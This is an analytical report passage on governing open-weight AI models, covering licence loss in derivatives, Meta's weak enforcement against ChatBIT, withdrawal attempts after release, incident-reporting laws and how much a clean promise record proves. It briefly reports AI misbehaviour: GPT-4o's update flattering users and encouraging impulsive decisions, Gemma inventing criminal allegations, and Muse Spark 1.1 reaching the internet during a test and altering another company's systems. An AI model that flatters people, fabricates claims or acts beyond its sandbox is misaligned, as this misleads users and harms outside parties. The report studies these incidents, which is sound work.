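For comparison, they scored licences on PyPI, the main library of Python software packages, from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict rules about sharing source code). Starting from packages that scored 1, the average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. The comparison is loose because a rule about sharing code is not a ban on harmful use. The loss at the first step was about as steep as for models, but the later levelling off supports their explanation. A software package lists its dependencies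 in a form that other programs can read, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities but not its licence notice, which somebody has to write again.

Restrictions also disappear when people build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 code projects, found that when developers built a model into an application, they replaced its restrictive licence with a permissive one 35.5% of the time. The projects kept only 0.4% of the obligations specific to machine learning. The audit's summary attributes this to developers unintentionally treating models like ordinary software libraries, which seems right for most of them. Sometimes a restriction survives but its origin goes unrecorded. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models that researchers fine-tuned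 from weights with a non-commercial restriction. The new models inherited the restriction, but neither the model nor the dataset licence field on Hugging Face recorded where it came from.

Xu and colleagues could only study what people publish, so their data excludes companies that fine-tune Llama for internal use and criminals with private copies. They relied on uploaders to disclose a model's parent, so they missed models whose uploaders hid it and may have undercounted lost notices. They excluded repositories with restricted access, which may leave out some of Meta's own, because Meta has required people to accept the licence before downloading Llama from Hugging Face. They covered only one platform at one moment. Most importantly, a lost notice doesn't mean that anyone misused the model, and the legal obligation may well survive without it.

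### What a developer needs to enforce its terms

To enforce a use policy, Meta has to learn that someone broke it, show that the model involved is Llama or a derivative, identify who is responsible, and bring them before a court with the power to act.

The hardest part of enforcing the licence is learning of a violation. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded copies of Llama unless somebody shares them, so it depends on other people to notice violations. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed uses.

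Model fingerprints are traits that survive modification well enough to help identify a model's ancestor. Some appear in a chatbot's answers, so investigators can check for them without the weights. A developer might train its model to give a peculiar reply to a secret question, then put that question to a service it suspects of using that model. Heavy retraining may erase the trait, and fingerprints are no more help with private copies than other tracing tools are.

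Fingerprints could also fill some of the gaps that Xu and colleagues found. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses them to infer missing information about models. It also compares the licences of parent and derived models to find conflicts, such as an OpenRAIL licence followed by one without its restrictions. A platform could run this check on every upload. But a fingerprint identifies only the model, so a platform couldn't use it to tell who is running a Llama derivative or whether they are writing phishing emails with it.

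Hosting companies can identify a user only if that user is their customer. Repositories such as Hugging Face don't see how people use the files, though they could at least stop licence notices from being lost.

Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule for models without a licence. When the platform copied a parent's licence to any unlicensed derivative, the horizon stayed at seven steps until the rule had been applied to well over half of the unlabelled models. Many of those models have no ancestor with a clear licence, so there is nothing to copy. When the platform required every model to have a licence, and treated it as restricted if nothing else was known, the horizon rose to about 20 steps on average at 75% enforcement. Some of that gain is artificial, because a default label fills in the model's page without establishing what the original developer intended.

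A developer that knows who broke its terms still has to win in court. Meta's licence gives the courts of California exclusive jurisdiction, which helps against a company in San Francisco but much less against someone with no presence or property in the United States. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* also notes, in discussing Creative Commons licences, that no court has decided what counts as a derivative of a model's weights. If a Llama derivative has lost Meta's notice and is labelled Apache, someone who downloads it can plausibly say that they never saw Meta's terms, and a judge may doubt that they agreed to them just by running the model.

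### ChatBIT and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions about military matters. They had described the chatbot, ChatBIT, in a June 2024 paper.

The researchers in this case identified themselves and named the base model, so Meta did not need a fingerprint to trace the model or have to guess who had used it. Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable use policy. The company also played down the importance of a single, outdated model. Within days, it announced that it would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors, which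 required an exception to its ban on military use.

Meta knew about the use, knew who was responsible and had publicly called it a violation, but it had no practical remedy. It could have declared the licence terminated, but the researchers would have kept the files, and a California court judgment would probably have had little effect on a military institute in Beijing. We found no lawsuit, termination or takedown by Meta over the case, though Meta could have sent a termination notice privately.

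If the researchers had used a hosted model, the developer could at least have closed their accounts, though the researchers might then have opened others under false names or moved to a Chinese model. The case is better evidence that licences are hard to enforce abroad than that Llama gave the Chinese military anything it could not have got elsewhere.

### Forbidding, acting and preventing

A developer that publishes an acceptable use policy could be promising to forbid certain uses, to act when it learns of a violation, or to prevent those uses altogether. Readers can easily assume the developer is promising prevention when it may be promising less.

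Meta has forbidden harmful uses of Llama and Muse Spark Open, but not of Glimmer, as anyone can check in the licences. Meta would break a promise to forbid such uses only if it published a model without the terms it had announced, which it could hardly do by accident. In the case of ChatBIT, the researchers breached the terms, not Meta. Meta's exceptions for American agencies are not a breach either, because Meta discloses them.

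Meta has not promised to act on violations. It invites reports and reserves the right to terminate licences, but "may terminate" leaves the decision to Meta, and neither the licence nor the FAQ commits it to investigate reports or reply to them. If it did nothing further about ChatBIT, it broke no commitment. This is the most disappointing gap in the terms, because Meta could make such a promise for open weights and keep it. It could promise to answer every credible report and to publish each year how many reports it received and how many licences it terminated. Outsiders could then compare those figures with the cases they knew about. Without publication, even a firm promise to act would be difficult to test, because outsiders could not tell whether Meta had written privately to a violator or done nothing.

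Meta's licences also do not promise to prevent misuse. Its FAQ describes protections "to help address potential misuse", which states an aim rather than a result. An outright promise to prevent military use would be the easiest to prove Meta had broken, since ChatBIT alone would have been sufficient evidence.

Glimmer's Apache licence does not restrict how the model is used, so if a foreign army builds its next chatbot on Glimmer, Meta will have no breach of a use restriction to act on.

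## Incident response and withdrawal after release

A licence gives a developer grounds to act against a user who breaks its terms, but it doesn't help when the model itself is faulty, because every copy has the fault, including those of users who follow the terms. Responding to such an incident takes five steps: detecting the problem, diagnosing its cause, containing the harm, correcting the model, and reporting the incident. A host can take all five within days. Developers of open-weight models have managed some of them, but in the best-known cases they never got control of the copies.

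### A rollback on a hosted model

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should.

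Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it did not want to destabilise the service. ChatGPT's GPT-4o users then had the old version back, including those who had not noticed a problem.

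The diagnosis took a few days longer, and OpenAI published it on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began. Its early view was that several training changes, each seemingly beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also admitted that it had launched the update even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

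OpenAI did badly at prevention, since none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Its advantages came after release, when it could see how people were using the model, still had the old version, and controlled every copy. But the rollback couldn't undo conversations people had already had. This account of the response comes from OpenAI itself.

### Four attempts at withdrawal

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers, whom it approved case by case. The following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through torrents, which let users share files without a central server.

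On 20 March 2023, a company acting for Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site (Meta, 2023). The notice named one repository, llama-dl, but alleged that most of other users' copies of it also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice couldn't remove the torrents or the files already on people's computers.

Meta's legal position was unusually strong, because only an approved group had permission to use the model. Three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were still asking what Meta had done to track where the model had gone and how people used it. In their letter, published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), they mentioned people who used Llama to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built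 from Llama. The researchers took down their public demonstration shortly after release because of its false and troubling answers, but Meta could not shut down the leaked copies of Llama.

Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, when its researchers deleted WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of another company's open model, a few hours after releasing it. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which was required before release, and was completing it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which hosted open models, had added WizardLM-2 to its service at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it there under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned".

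A few hours was therefore too long for a withdrawal to work, at least for a model that Microsoft had announced with fanfare. Withdrawal might work better for an obscure model. The stakes were also lower than the headlines implied, because although Microsoft had skipped a test, nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

The delay lasted months for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the model, contained links to child sexual abuse images. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of the model for download. The nonprofit that ran the dataset removed it at once and published a cleaned version eight months later with more than 2,000 of those links removed, but this did not change models already trained on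 the original.

Runway, the company that created the model, left it on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. But the researcher David Evan Harris had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still public, so outside pressure probably contributed.

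By then the model had been widely copied. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), a commentary by campaigners who had pressed for its removal, cites a count of more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before it was taken down. The model was still available on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told the campaigners that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Somebody also put the model back on Hugging Face, on a page called *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. The page describes its file as "hash-identical" to Runway's, meaning that the two files have the same checksum.

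Google withdrew the least. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented criminal allegations against her and linked to news articles that did not exist. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes a statement in which Google said non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Gemma remained available to developers through an API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

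*Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, argues that Google had contained nothing, because developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications. She was right that copies remained in use, but Google's step still dealt with a real problem, because casual users were treating a developer's tool as a reference work. Blackburn also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. Google could do that for its own services, but not for the copies of Gemma that other people held.

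She made a better point about prevention. Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent the allegations when asked the same question, which suggests that Google knew how to do better. But one question is weak evidence, and a hosted model may have filters or search access that a downloaded one lacks.

| Case | What the developer withdrew | What remained | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
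| Llama (2023) | Access through 403 GitHub repositories | Torrents and private copies | Send notices to other sites that hosted the files |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | The official downloads, within hours | Re-uploads and OctoAI's hosted version | Finish the missed test, publish the results and release a tested version |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | The official download page, eight months after the Stanford report | The copy on Civitai, re-uploads and hundreds of derivatives | Explain the fault and ask platforms to remove copies |
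| Gemma (2025) | Access through AI Studio | The API, downloaded weights and applications built on them | Close the API, take down the downloads, or publish a corrected model |

Platforms have trouble containing models too. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed the models. Users organised an archive, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The notice period was fair to uploaders, but it also gave other users time to copy the models.

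MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban on a dangerous model would bind both repositories like Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run it. He compares this with gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison is fair for ordinary businesses, since few would build a product on a banned model. It's less reassuring for a model that could help a few people do enormous damage, because those people would make the effort to find a torrent. MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach hosts abroad, and he looks to cooperation with China to address this.

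### Which steps survive release

Problems are much harder for a developer to detect once a model's weights are public. OpenAI found its problem by watching how people used the model, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. Outsiders reported the problems with Stable Diffusion and Gemma, and the Llama leak was announced on a public message board. Microsoft did find its own mistake, but it was an error in the release procedure, unrelated to what users did.

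*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, examines these difficulties using 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Participants described open-weight models as harder to monitor than others and "impossible to retract". This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but all four withdrawals are consistent with it.

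Rao and colleagues also discuss harms spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody could recognise them from a single case. Sycophancy can be one of these harms, since a single flattering conversation looks harmless and the user may have enjoyed it. A host can look for a pattern across millions of conversations, although OpenAI's trial with a small group of users missed the sycophancy. Nobody can do the same for a downloaded model, because the conversations are on separate machines.

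Release limits diagnosis much less than other parts of incident response. The developer still has its training records, and outsiders can examine the published files. OctoAI published its own toxicity results for WizardLM-2 without waiting for Microsoft. Stanford's researchers could trace the problem with Stable Diffusion to its source because the training dataset was public, which is rare even among open-weight models. But the developer often lacks details of a particular incident, such as what the user typed, what settings they used, and whether they had modified the model first. These details may exist only on the user's computer.

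Releasing a corrected model doesn't necessarily stop people from using the faulty one. Stability AI, which paid for the computing that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, released later versions that it says it trained on filtered data. People still downloaded version 1.5 millions of times a month. Some may have preferred it because it was lightly filtered, and others probably had software that depended on it.

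It may also be unclear who should act. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and who can act on what monitoring finds. Stability AI said it had neither released nor maintained Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hugging Face told the campaigners that it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which didn't reply. Any of these companies could have helped, for example by publishing a warning, but only Runway and the platforms could take down a download page. If the model had been hosted, one company would have been able to act and would have been to blame if it didn't.

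The last step, reporting, doesn't require control of the copies. A developer can tell the public or a regulator whatever it knows, and Meta promises in its framework to report critical incidents "as appropriate". Laws have started to limit that discretion.

### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, and neither law makes an exception for open weights.

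The Californian definition nevertheless fits hosted models better. It covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modifies or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
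- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The first kind hardly applies once a developer has published the weights, because downloading them is no longer unauthorised and most open licences allow people to modify them. Misuse of a downloaded copy would therefore usually have to qualify under the second, which has a very high threshold. None of the five cases above would clearly have been reportable.

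The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. A serious incident can be one death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track such incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

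The Act's open-source exemption does not remove the duty to report serious incidents. It spares developers only some of the documentation required by Article 53, and it does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that, as Constantin notes, includes frontier releases. The reporting duty is in a different article, which applies only to models with systemic risk, whether open or closed.

The more important difference is which models each law covers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, while SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at any one step, so by the same rough arithmetic as for Muse Glimmer, it would need about 400 trillion training tokens to pass the Californian threshold but only about 40 trillion to pass the European one. A large model could plausibly be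 trained on 40 trillion tokens but not on 400 trillion, though later stages of training also count and could add a great deal of computation. Meta may therefore have a legal duty to report incidents with this model in the EU but not in California.

The Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines for its signatories, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Meta did not sign, but it still has to comply with the Act and would need to show its compliance in some other way.

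The United States has a voluntary federal programme for reviewing the safety of AI models. MacCarthy says that little is known about it, but that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

### Reporting what the developer cannot see

These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. Suppose someone uses a private copy of an open-weight model to disable a hospital's computers, and police identify the model six months later. If the incident meets the legal definition, the developer's 15 days to report it begin when somebody tells the company, so it breaks no law by not reporting during those six months.

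The same duty has more force for a hosted model because the host has logs, and an investigator can ask what was in them, who read them, and when. A host that ignored obvious warnings would have trouble claiming that it had discovered nothing. For a downloaded copy, the developer can usually make that claim truthfully.

A duty like this could discourage a developer from looking for incidents. Watching derivatives and online forums costs money, and anything the developer finds may trigger the deadline for an embarrassing report. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and may prefer to keep useful but unflattering information to themselves. This is probably a larger problem for open weights, because a host already has to watch its traffic to keep the service running, while a developer of open weights has to make a separate effort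 to learn about incidents.

The duty still has some effect, because developers can see many incidents that happen before release or on their own systems. MacCarthy describes one involving Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's hosted model. Irregular, the outside company running a cybersecurity test, misconfigured its set-up, which let the model get onto the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after putting the model on sale. SB 53 probably did not require the disclosure unless somebody was hurt. But the people involved knew which model was responsible and what it had done. If a stranger's downloaded copy had done the same thing, the victim would have had to work that out from the damage.

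For open weights, a duty to search for incidents would be more useful than a duty to report only those the developer happens to learn about. Signatories to the Code of Practice accept something like this duty. They agree to check sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. A developer can do all of this without hosting the model, and a regulator could ask to see the results. California also lets members of the public report critical incidents directly to the state, so the authorities may learn of one before the developer does.

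SB 53 requires the developer to report incidents, but legislators could extend that duty to large companies that host other developers' open models. This would cover much of the commercial use of these models, but not copies that people run privately.

### Who gets into the case reports

The four open-weight cases are a poor sample because they were likely to attract news coverage. They involve Meta, Microsoft, Google and what was then the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face, and the complaint about Google's Gemma came from a US senator. A participant in NIST's workshops said that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage". Google might never have heard about the allegations Gemma invented if they had been about someone less prominent.

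Incident databases only partly correct for this, because they draw heavily on the press, and Rao and colleagues cite research finding that each database uses its own criteria. Counting is difficult even for famous cases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, groups 18 reports about abuse images and image generators as one incident. That is reasonable if the incident is the discovery of the tainted dataset, but the total does not show how many people went on to use the models to make such images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making abuse images.

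The sources for these accounts also have a stake in them. OpenAI wanted to reassure its customers, and Runway had reason to describe its removal as routine. The campaigners against Stable Diffusion 1.5 wanted to show that campaigning works, and Blackburn was in a dispute with Google. Their accounts agree on what each company removed but are less reliable about why.

We also don't know how much good the removals did. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stopped using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway took it down. One re-uploaded archive of the model had only three downloads in a month, against more than 6 million for Runway's page when it was removed. That could mean that most people gave up, or that they went to a more popular copy.

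Successful withdrawals are especially likely to be missing from the known cases. If a small company deleted a model ten minutes after publishing it, before anyone had made a copy, journalists would find no re-uploads and the company would have no reason to mention it. The known cases therefore probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is. They also all date from 2025 or earlier, and none involved a model with hacking skills like those of GLM-5.3, so we can't infer from them how a developer would cope if it had to withdraw a much more dangerous model.

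## What a record with few breaches shows about Meta

None of the cases described so far is a clear breach of a safety promise by Meta. It came closest when it rewrote its framework in 2026 without giving a reason for the most important change, and when it released Muse Spark Open before the full evaluation report, but it could defend both. How much credit Meta deserves depends on how many of its promises outsiders could have seen it break, and on how an observer treats missing evidence. Meta's record looks quite different if missing evidence is treated as a pass, as it is when someone counts breaches, than if it is treated as a fail, as researchers who score compliance usually do.

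### A zero for securing model weights

In July 2023 Meta and six other AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excludes leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

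The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%. Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 67%, level with Amazon and behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But it scored 0% on the commitment to secure model weights.

Most of the other companies also scored zero on weight security. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 23%, apparently because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table. Meta's score is zero in both the text and the table.

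That zero combines three indicators. Wang and colleagues found that Meta did not specifically describe any security practices for the weights of its Llama models. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of doing so. The third indicator is whether only staff who need the weights can access them, but its published explanation repeats the sentence about insider threats, probably by mistake, so readers can't tell what the scorers found.

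Meta's score of 0 means only that the researchers found too little evidence. Meta may have failed to protect its weights, but the score doesn't show that it did. The best-known loss of Meta's weights, the leak of the first Llama model, happened in March 2023, four months before Meta made this commitment.

Or Meta may have protected the weights and said little about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, so Meta could have kept its security promise without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too much detail could help a thief, but answer that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. This seems right, since Anthropic got credit for merely indicating that it had an insider risk programme, and knowing that would be of little use to a thief.

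The commitment may also fit Meta imperfectly. The researchers judged each company mainly on its flagship model, which for Meta was Llama 3.3, and restricting access to a file that anyone can download makes little sense. But the commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and every open-weight model is unreleased until its developer publishes it. Someone who stole the weights two months before release would have them before Meta had finished its safety tests, and Meta might have decided after those tests not to publish the model at all.

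Meta's 0% score seems to reflect silence, since the scorers' explanations describe missing documentation rather than any lapse in security. A reader who sees only the score would probably assume something worse.

The study took the opposite approach to watermarking, another promise that doesn't fit every company. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for it, which gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. Without those four indicators for Anthropic and the three on weight security for Meta, Anthropic's score falls from 80% to 77% and Meta's rises from 67% to 74%. The gap shrinks from 13 points to 3. Removing all three is too generous to Meta, because it does have unreleased weights to protect, but the change shows how much a ranking can depend on how the study scores promises that don't fit.

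Information sharing raised a similar problem. Meta claimed to have met this commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers gave no credit for that because they required companies to share something that wasn't already public. But they did credit Meta for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members exchange information about risks. Open-weight developers naturally share what they know by publishing it, but that is a bad way to warn other companies about an unfixed weakness.

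Wang and colleagues advise governments to tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. They also want precise wording and public evidence, such as a progress report after six months. Their example of a bad fit is a company that hardly develops models but promises to guard model weights. They prefer the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms.

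Tailoring could also make it too easy to keep a clean record. If a government only deletes the promises an open-weight developer cannot keep, the developer has fewer promises to break and the public is no safer. Replacing each deleted promise with a feasible one would be better. For example, Meta cannot monitor private copies of Muse Spark Open, but it could promise to test the most downloaded derivatives every three months and publish the results.

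### Silence about use and enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose, whether or not they had promised to. Two of its team members also worked on the White House study, and the methods are similar, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, roughly half its score. The researchers changed the indicators substantially between the two years, which may explain part of the fall. Companies with open flagship models did better on average than those with closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. A company can evidently publish its weights and still disclose little about how it made the model or what happened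 to it afterwards.

The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives Meta's score on each indicator for Llama 4. On several indicators, a company could earn the point by admitting that it did not do what the indicator covers or did not have the information.

| What Meta could disclose | Score | Would an admission have earned the point? |
|---|---|---|
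| Which uses it forbids | 1 | Not needed |
| How it enforces its use policy | 0 | Yes |
| How often it enforces the policy | 0 | Yes |
| Which outside products use the model most | 0 | Yes |
| How it protects the weights from theft | 0 | Yes |
| How it defends its own products against attacks | 0 | Yes |
| How much people use the model through each channel | 0 | No |
| How it handles reports of misuse | 0 | No |

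Meta published its list of forbidden uses but, by these scores, disclosed nothing about enforcing it. A line reserving the right to terminate accounts would not have earned the point. But Meta could have earned both enforcement points by stating that it did not enforce the policy, if that was true. It could also have said that it didn't know which outside products used Llama 4 most.

Open-weight developers have a good excuse for not knowing such things, and Meta uses it in its Llama FAQ, but Stanford CRFM recorded no such answer from Meta on these indicators. Meta seems to have chosen not to give one, since the researchers gathered information themselves only for six other companies.

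The excuse also doesn't apply to the models Meta runs itself. Meta used Llama 4 in its own apps and reported a billion monthly users for its assistant, Meta AI. When the researchers asked which channels gave it usage data, Meta answered only "Meta's Family of Apps". It did not name the apps, give any usage volume, or describe how the apps resist attacks, though it could have provided all of this from its own systems.

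Meta even lost the point for listing its commitments to governments, because it mentioned the Seoul commitments but left out those it had made to the White House. Outsiders need a complete list of a company's promises to check whether it has kept them all.

These scores predate the 2026 framework, in which Meta promised much fuller reports on its most capable models. If Meta keeps that promise, it should score better on testing and risk, but perhaps not on use and enforcement.

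### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much a clean record can prove. The numbers here are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate for Meta.

Suppose a developer has made a number of testable promises. It breaks each one with the same probability, independently of the others, and outsiders detect every breach. Before looking at the record, we treat every breach rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the developer then keeps all *n* promises, the probability that its true breach rate is below *p* is:

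1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1)

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives an upper bound that we can be 95% sure the breach rate does not exceed:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1))

With 20 promises and no breaches, the bound is about 13%. With five promises and no breaches, it is about 39%, so the developer might still have a breach rate above one third. With no promises, the bound stays at its starting value of 95%.

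We can also use the record to judge whether a developer is reliable or unreliable. If a reliable developer breaks 5% of its promises and an unreliable one breaks 30%, the reliable developer keeps all of 20 promises with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the unreliable one does so with probability 0.70^20, or about 0.08%. A clean record is therefore about 449 times as likely from the reliable developer.

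If outsiders detect only 30% of breaches, the chance that a given promise leads to a known breach falls from 5% to 1.5% for the reliable developer and from 30% to 9% for the unreliable one, so both will usually have no known breaches.

| Testable promises | Breaches detected | Reliable developer looks clean | Unreliable developer looks clean | Odds favouring the reliable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
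| 20 | All | 36% | 0.08% | 449 to 1 |
| 5 | All | 77% | 17% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 30% | 74% | 15% | 4.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 30% | 93% | 62% | 1.5 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be reliable or unreliable would be 82% confident that it was reliable after seeing no breaches of five promises, if every breach is detected. If only 30% of breaches are detected, they would be 60% confident.

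Twenty promises that outsiders mostly cannot check are worth about as much as five they can check completely. A company that hosts all its models may make more promises than Meta, but its clean record proves little more than Meta's if it keeps most of the evidence on its own servers.

The example is too optimistic about how much a clean record shows. Promises are rarely independent, because the same managers and commercial pressure affect many of them. If all 20 were either kept or broken together, a clean record would favour the reliable developer by only 1.4 to 1, the same as a single kept promise. An unreliable developer may also be better at hiding its breaches.

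How hard the promises are to keep matters too. Suppose a developer makes only easy ones, which a reliable company breaks 2% of the time and an unreliable one 5%. The reliable company is then only about 1.9 times as likely as the unreliable one to keep 20 out of 20. A developer can therefore have a long, fully visible and clean record that is very weak evidence of how it would behave when a promise became hard to keep.

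Counting sentences in a policy document would also miscount promises. Meta's promise to publish a preparedness report is one sentence, but Meta has to keep it for each new frontier model, so it can be tested many times over the years. A promise to consider something at the next revision may be tested once or not at all.

### Why Meta's record is clean

Meta may have few breaches because it avoided promises it could not keep. It has never promised to withdraw downloaded models or prevent fine-tuning, and it refused to sign the European Code of Practice. Constantin reported that it also would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. This restraint has some merit, because a company that promised to prevent all misuse of a downloadable model would be misleading people from the start.

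However, Meta also left out promises that it could have kept, such as answering credible reports of misuse or publishing every full evaluation before releasing the weights. Leaving these out protects Meta's record but does not make Meta more honest. Meta did make some difficult promises. It accepted the White House commitment on weight security, and it promised to keep monitoring its chemical and biological safeguards, which it can do only partly for downloaded copies. Avoiding promises therefore explains some of Meta's clean record, and Meta deserves credit for avoiding them mainly where it also tells people what it cannot do.

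The record is also less informative, because fewer of Meta's promises can visibly fail. This is the best supported of the explanations, since it follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on Meta's motives. A less informative record isn't evidence that Meta is unreliable, but it gives people little reason to change their minds, whether they trusted Meta or distrusted it because of its history with social media.

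On some points Meta's record is more informative than a hosting company's, because outsiders can test the weights. If Meta had put a false figure among the detailed safety results in Muse Spark Open's model card, competitors and university researchers would have the means and a motive to expose it. For such claims, detection could approach 100%. In the worked example, that rate made five promises as valuable as 20 whose breaches were hard to detect.

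This advantage depends on Meta making claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Outsiders can check a refusal rate on a named test, but no experiment can clearly disprove Meta's statement that the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Meta has not always supplied figures that can be checked. Wang and colleagues found that the model card for Llama 3.3 described Meta's adversarial testing methods but gave no results, so outsiders who tested the weights had nothing to compare their findings with.

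Meta's figures could also go unrefuted because nobody has tested them. Muse Spark Open had been public for only seven weeks by early December 2026, so the lack of a published refutation is still weak evidence that the figures are accurate. It will be stronger evidence after a year if independent laboratories report that they have reproduced them.

Even then, the evidence would concern what Meta said about the files. It would show that Meta measures its models honestly, which is valuable, but it would not show that Meta investigates reports of misuse. The worked example obscures this difference because it gives each developer a single breach rate for every kind of promise.

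### When publishing the weights is itself a breach

Releasing weights usually reduces the number of promises a developer can be caught breaking, but the release could itself break a promise. Suppose a developer has promised to make a dangerous model available only with working safeguards. If it then publishes the weights, knowing that other people can cheaply remove those safeguards, it arguably breaks the promise on the day of release, before anyone has misused the model. This breach would be easy to detect because anyone can see that the weights are public.

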